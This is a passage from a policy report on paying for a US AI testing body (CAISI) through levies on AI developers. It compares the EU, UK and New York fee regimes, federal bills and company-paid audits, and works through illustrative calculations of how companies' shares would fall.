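In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2000) finds that trust funds have made politicians honor long-term promises, partly because people who expect the money can claim a moral right to it. He rejects the common views that such commitments can't last, because a later Congress can repeal any law, and that past commitments leave later politicians almost no choice. But he finds that the funds have been poor at saving money in advance, and that they work best when they "harness, rather than … override" the incentives politicians already have.

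That distinction fits the two nuclear levies well. Appropriators who fund the NRC get a working regulator while using little of their spending limit. To use the waste fund, they had to cut programs their colleagues wanted and build a site Nevada opposed, with benefits spread over many decades. The companies' contracts bound later governments, but only to pay damages.

Making the waste fund a formal trust fund, which Hezir suggested, probably wouldn't have changed this. Bearden points out that the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund and the Superfund trust fund for cleaning up toxic sites faced the same spending limits.

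Congress can also use general revenue to keep a promise after the earmarked money runs short. GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* found that 11 of the 13 funds it examined also received general revenue. A 2015 law, for example, gave the Highway Trust Fund $70 billion. Road users and builders are numerous and organized, and they can press Congress to cover a shortfall.

Congress may also pass a levy but refuse to earmark the revenue. President Carter proposed a tax on oil companies' windfall profits, with the proceeds reserved for an Energy Security Trust Fund. In a Harris poll, 85 percent of respondents supported the idea of the fund. According to *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, Congress accepted the tax in 1980 but rejected the fund. Supporters of a levy on AI companies could face the same outcome, because lawmakers who want the revenue don't necessarily want to spend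 it on testing.

### Writing a levy that adds money

If Congress charged AI companies $74 million a year to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million, whether other programs lost money would depend on how the law treated the fee revenue.

| Treatment of the $74 million | CAISI's budget | Spending limit used in the bill that funds NIST | Taken from other programs in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
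| Subtracted from CAISI's appropriation, as at the NRC | $84 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| CAISI may spend it without an annual vote, as the National Science Foundation does with its visa fees | $84 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Paid to the Treasury, with spending left to ordinary appropriations, as in the waste fund | $84 million, if Congress appropriates it | $84 million | $74 million |

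Under the waste fund's rules, companies would pay $74 million, but CAISI would still have to compete for funding as it does now. The levy would be additive only under the other two treatments.

Congress would keep more control if the fees were subtracted from an appropriation, but CAISI would still need a vote every year and could still be affected by a shutdown, as the NRC was. Permanent authority to spend the fees would avoid the annual vote, but appropriators might resist giving up control. In either case, unless the law included triggers like those for the drug fee, Congress could let the fees replace CAISI's original $10 million, much as it made NRC license holders pay costs that taxes had covered.

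## Making AI and internet companies pay for their regulators

The European Union, Britain and New York State have passed laws that make technology companies pay for their oversight. Google and Meta, which develop advanced AI, already pay the EU fee. None of these laws funds a body that tests AI models before release, but they show how a government can divide a regulator's costs among a few very large companies, and what those companies object to.

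### Europe's fee on the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets rules for how online services handle illegal content and other risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, directly supervises the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the act requires it to charge them for this work. It sets the fee in three steps:

1. It estimates what the supervision will cost in the following year, including staff, software and outside experts.
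2. It divides that sum among the companies according to how many people use each service in an average month.
3. It limits each company's fee to 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit in the preceding financial year, as Euronews (2025) reports.

Meta said its fee for 2024 was €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). With the limit on fees, that is the most a company with a profit of €22 billion could be charged.

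The companies paid €45 million for supervision in 2024 and €58 million for 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*). They paid €54.8 million for 2026. EU law reserves this money for supervision, so the platform team doesn't compete for it with farm subsidies or research grants.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the Commission spent €46.1 million on enforcing the act in 2025, and that the fee covered €42.6 million of it, or 92 percent. The EU's ordinary budget paid for tasks the fee can't cover, such as monitoring national laws and writing general guidance. The fee supported the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff. It also paid two existing public bodies for expert help, with €5 million going to the EU's intellectual property office and €1 million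 to a research center that studies algorithms. An American levy could likewise let CAISI pay national laboratories for tests that it can't run itself.

The Commission collected more for 2025 than it could spend. Of the €58.2 million it had forecast in costs, €15.7 million, about 27 percent, was left over. Roughly half of the surplus came from new staff arriving later than planned, and the rest from lower spending than expected on things like contracts and software. The Commission will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027, so the money can't pile up as it did in the Nuclear Waste Fund.

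### Eleven lawsuits over the fee

Meta and TikTok sued over their first fees, and on September 10, 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong legal form. The method appeared in the individual decisions sent to each company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, such an essential method should have been set out in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member governments can reject.

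The court found no error in the companies' duty to pay, and they got no refund. It kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. Both judgments were under appeal at the end of March 2026. By then the Commission faced eleven cases over the fee, including challenges from Google, Amazon and the clothing retailer Zalando. Even so, every company had paid its latest bill by the deadline.

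The lawsuits have therefore created legal work for the Commission but have not reduced its income so far. Judging by these cases, writing the formula into the law itself would be a simple precaution for anyone drafting an AI levy. If an agency sets the formula later, each payer can challenge it, and a company with a bill of €11 million can easily afford the lawyers.

The judgment didn't settle another of the companies' complaints. Because the limit depends on profit, a platform that loses money pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta and TikTok argued that this was unfair to profitable companies, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). The complaint is reasonable, because the platforms together are supposed to cover the Commission's estimated costs. The same rule would work badly for AI, because a young developer can train some of the world's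 most capable models while losing billions of dollars a year.

### Britain's charge on revenue

Britain chose a simpler formula for online safety. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make online services protect their users and to recover its costs from the larger services. The UK government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* says the system is intended to be "cost neutral to the exchequer".

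Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains how the regulator calculates its fees. Ofcom divides its costs by the total worldwide revenue that the paying companies earn from the regulated parts of their services, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own revenue from those parts. Companies pay only if this revenue is at least £250 million and at least £10 million of it comes from British users. Ofcom carries any surplus or shortfall into the next year.

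Ofcom has indicated a rate of 0.02 to 0.03 percent of qualifying revenue, according to *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A company with £10 billion of qualifying revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million a year, and one that only just reached the threshold would pay £50,000 to £75,000. Companies that lose money must also pay, so the complaint that Meta and TikTok made in Luxembourg does not apply.

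A charge on revenue creates a different problem, because somebody has to decide which revenue counts. Large companies often sell several services together, and only some of them fall under the act. Ofcom asks each company to divide its revenue on a "just and reasonable basis" and explain how it did so. More than 40 companies came forward in the first year. Some didn't supply the evidence Ofcom had recommended, and it sent formal demands for information before it could set the rate. An AI regulator would face a harder version of this problem, because a company that adds an AI model to its search engine or office software without raising the price may have no AI revenue in its accounts.

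Ofcom sent its first invoices in October 2026, three years after the UK's Online Safety Act became law. The European Commission set its first fees in November 2023, about a year after the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. A levy that Congress passed in 2027 might therefore bring in nothing before 2028, or even 2030. An office funded by the levy would need an appropriation to cover the years before the first payments.

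### New York's AI office

New York has gone further than the EU or Britain by charging AI developers specifically. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to administer safety rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

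The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), directs the department to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must register and pay their share to operate a frontier model in New York. A developer that fails to register or pay can face a penalty equal to the amount it owes, and failing to register also costs $1,000 a day.

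The law makes developers fund the office but sets no rate, total or formula. "Pro rata" could mean equal shares, shares by revenue or shares by the number of models, and the office will have to choose when it writes its rules. The European litigation suggests that developers will examine that choice closely.

The office is still very small. It hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Developers don't have to pay until January, so the state presumably covered the first costs itself. The attorney general, who can sue developers that break the law, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The funding clause doesn't mention the attorney general, so the state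 may have to pay for that unit with ordinary state money.

The office will receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, collect developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and publish an annual report from 2028. It has no duty to test models. The developers' money will mainly pay for staff to read their submissions, which costs much less than a laboratory. New York is a useful precedent for charging AI companies, but it is little evidence of whether they would pay for something on the scale of an $84 million CAISI.

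A federal challenge could also end the levy. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court struck down the RAISE Act, or Congress overrode it, the office would lose its income and its powers. California's law covers the same developers but has no equivalent registration requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

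### One European department with two ways to pay

The European Commission's technology department runs both the platform team and the European AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Platforms fund the platform team through an annual fee, but the AI Act has no such fee, so the AI Office depends on the EU's ordinary budget and on staff the Commission can spare.

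In early 2024 the Commission planned to fill the AI Office's original 100 posts by recruiting 80 people from elsewhere and transferring 20 from inside the Commission, according to Euronews (2024). The transfers would have taken staff directly from other work. The cost of the 80 recruits was less visible, but member governments agree on a ceiling for the EU's budget for seven years at a time, so the Commission couldn't spend the money for those salaries on something else.

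The office has since grown to more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that it plans to hire another 53 to centralize enforcement of the AI Act and run a scheme that lets companies try out new systems under supervision. The Commission began enforcing key parts of the act on August 2, 2026.

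The AI Office matches the fee-funded platform team in headcount, so an organization can reach that size without a fee. But all 138 fee-funded posts go to supervising platforms, while the AI Office also promotes the use of AI and coordinates with other countries. A critic writing in European Business Review complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff to implement the AI Act and then spread them across the office's other tasks. A legal earmark makes it harder to divert staff this way. The Commission can charge platforms only for the supervisory tasks listed in the Digital Services Act, and must report each year on how it spent the money.

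The platform team cost about €153,000 per full-time post in 2025. At that average, 140 people would cost the EU's budget about €21 million a year, and the 40 in the safety unit about €6 million. Besides staff, the fee paid €21 million for the platform team's contractors, software and databases. An office that tests AI models needs to spend at least as much on such things, mainly computing, and a transfer of staff can't provide that money.

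The Commission hasn't tried to extend its platform fee. It has no plans to charge a fee for enforcing the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies treat competitors, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

### Who would pay under the federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would create a stronger AI regulator inside the Department of Commerce, with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with Jay Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

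Public debate about the bills has focused far more on powers than on who would pay. But how each bill divides the work shows where most of the cost would fall.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Power over release | Work left for public staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models | Supervising the verifiers |
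| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release | Supervising the verifiers and deciding on approvals |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | The evaluations themselves |

The SAFE AI Act would need the most public money. If the government placed ten evaluators in each of five companies, they would cost $17.5 million a year, based on the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person for CAISI. That is more than CAISI's whole appropriation, and it excludes computing costs. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models gain capabilities, and someone would have to check that they complied.

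A bill could authorize that money, but authorization alone would leave CAISI like the National Science Foundation since 2022, with new duties and a nearly flat budget. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. That would give appropriators at least one annual bill in which to provide the money, or give the department time to write the rules for a fee.

The MONITOR Act would offer the firmest basis for a fee because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach. Developers waiting for a license would have the same reason to pay for faster decisions that drug companies had in 1992. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would gain less from a well-staffed regulator, and Congress would have to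 impose the fee without offering much in return.

Like the CAISI bill, all three will probably have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. That gives their sponsors a chance to settle the funding while few people have a stake in the old text.

### Audits that companies buy themselves

Governments can also make developers pay for safety checks without collecting any money. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in May 2026 on third-party verification of developers' compliance. Smith Moses (2026), a service that tracks legislation, listed the bill as still in committee.

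An audit that a developer pays for needs no appropriation, so it doesn't count against a subcommittee's spending limit or take money from NIST's other laboratories. It can start as soon as the developer and auditor sign a contract, whereas the British and European levies took one to three years to bring in their first payments. It is the quickest option available to a government that wants more testing in 2027 and can't raise CAISI's budget before March.

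Because developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that reports serious problems could lose the client, and other developers might avoid it. The FDA depends less directly on the drug companies that pay its fees, because they can't take their applications to a rival agency. The government could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself or by making developers change auditors every few years.

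Mandatory audits would also leave the government without several abilities that it would need:

- Someone in government has to judge whether an audit was any good, and that takes people who could have run the tests themselves.
- Auditors without security clearances can't use classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking groups.
- Chinese developers of models that anyone can download are unlikely to hire an auditor because the White House asks them to. Testing those models is part of CAISI's job.
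- After an incident, officials need advice from experts who don't work for the company involved.

Private audits could even make it harder for CAISI to build these abilities. Audit firms would compete with CAISI for the same engineers, and could offer higher salaries because developers would pay for the audits. The resulting vacancies at CAISI would harm the public without appearing in any budget table.

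Auditors could do the routine examinations, and a small levy could pay for public staff to set the standards, repeat a sample of the tests and handle the classified work. If five developers split the $26 million cost of the limited version of CAISI equally, each would pay $5.2 million.

### Raising $84 million from five developers

The $84 million version of CAISI would cost five developers $16.8 million each a year if they paid equally. If Congress kept the existing $10 million appropriation and charged companies only for the rest, each would pay $14.8 million.

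Equal shares are easy to administer but take a larger percentage of revenue from smaller companies. The table below shows three ways to raise an $84 million levy from five invented companies with combined revenue of $200 billion. The last column assumes that company A earns only $10 billion of its $100 billion from AI, while the others earn all their revenue from it.

| Company | Revenue | Equal share | Equal share as percentage of revenue | Share by total revenue | Share by AI revenue |
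|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $16.8 million | 0.02% | $42.0 million | $7.6 million |
| B | $60 billion | $16.8 million | 0.03% | $25.2 million | $45.8 million |
| C | $30 billion | $16.8 million | 0.06% | $12.6 million | $22.9 million |
| D | $9 billion | $16.8 million | 0.19% | $3.8 million | $6.9 million |
| E | $1 billion | $16.8 million | 1.68% | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |

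If the five companies pay equal shares, E pays a hundred times as large a percentage of its revenue as A does. If they are charged by total revenue, each pays 0.042 percent, somewhat above the rate Ofcom has indicated. At Ofcom's rate, the five would need combined revenue of $280 billion to $420 billion to raise the same sum.

The definition of revenue matters as much as the choice between equal and proportional shares. When the levy counts only AI revenue, A's bill falls from $42 million to $7.6 million and B's nearly doubles. A diversified company like A would argue for counting only AI revenue, and a company that sells only AI would argue for counting all revenue. New York's $500 million threshold includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so it covers all the revenue of a search or social media group. Ofcom counts only revenue from the regulated parts of a business.

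An American levy shouldn't copy the European rule that caps the fee at 0.05 percent of a company's profit. Under that cap, raising $84 million would take combined profits of $168 billion. If company A earned $25 billion and the others broke even or lost money, the levy could raise only $12.5 million.

### A levy with very few payers

The strongest practical objection to an AI levy is that so few companies would pay it. When a nuclear plant closes, more than 90 other reactors share its part of the fee. If one of five AI developers stopped training frontier models, each of the others would pay $21 million instead of $16.8 million. If the five paid in proportion to revenue and company A left, the rate for the rest would double.

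The annual total would stay predictable only if the law let the regulator adjust the rate each year to cover its costs, as Ofcom does. If one company left, the others would then make up the difference. Most could easily afford this, since even a doubled rate would take less than 0.1 percent of their revenue. Congress could also charge cloud companies that rent out computing power for AI training, though they would object that they don't control what their customers build.

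A regulator with five payers might also hesitate to offend one of them, which is the same worry about capture that people have about the FDA. The European fee offers some reassurance because the Commission estimates its own costs and bills the platforms, which get no regular negotiation over its goals like the one drug companies hold every five years. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act. By the end of that year it had opened 19 formal proceedings against large platforms. A few years of enforcement can't prove that the Commission is independent, but it has confronted the companies that pay it.

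A badly designed levy would hurt companies entering the market most. A developer with exactly $500 million in revenue would pay nothing under New York's law, which covers only developers above that figure. If it earned slightly more and a national levy used the same threshold with equal shares, it would owe about $16.8 million, or 3.4 percent of its revenue. If shares were instead proportional to revenue, at a rate of 0.042 percent, it would owe about $210,000. Proportional shares would therefore solve most of the problem, and the levy could also apply only to revenue above the threshold, so that a company just over it would owe almost nothing.

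A revenue threshold can also miss companies that need oversight. A well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it sells anything, and it would pay no levy even if testing its model cost as much as testing a rival's. New York's law originally defined large developers by their computing, but the legislature switched to revenue in the final version. The first FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, instead covered companies based on how much they invest in AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A levy on that spending would reach developers that have investors but few customers. Companies could try to lower their bills by relabeling research as something else, but they could do the same with AI revenue.

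Customers would pay part of any levy but would hardly notice it. If developers passed on the whole of a 0.042 percent levy, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by less than one cent. If companies paid equal shares instead, company E would have to add 34 cents to the same subscription to recover its fee, while A would have to add about a third of a cent. Because E competes with A for customers, it would probably have to absorb much of the cost.
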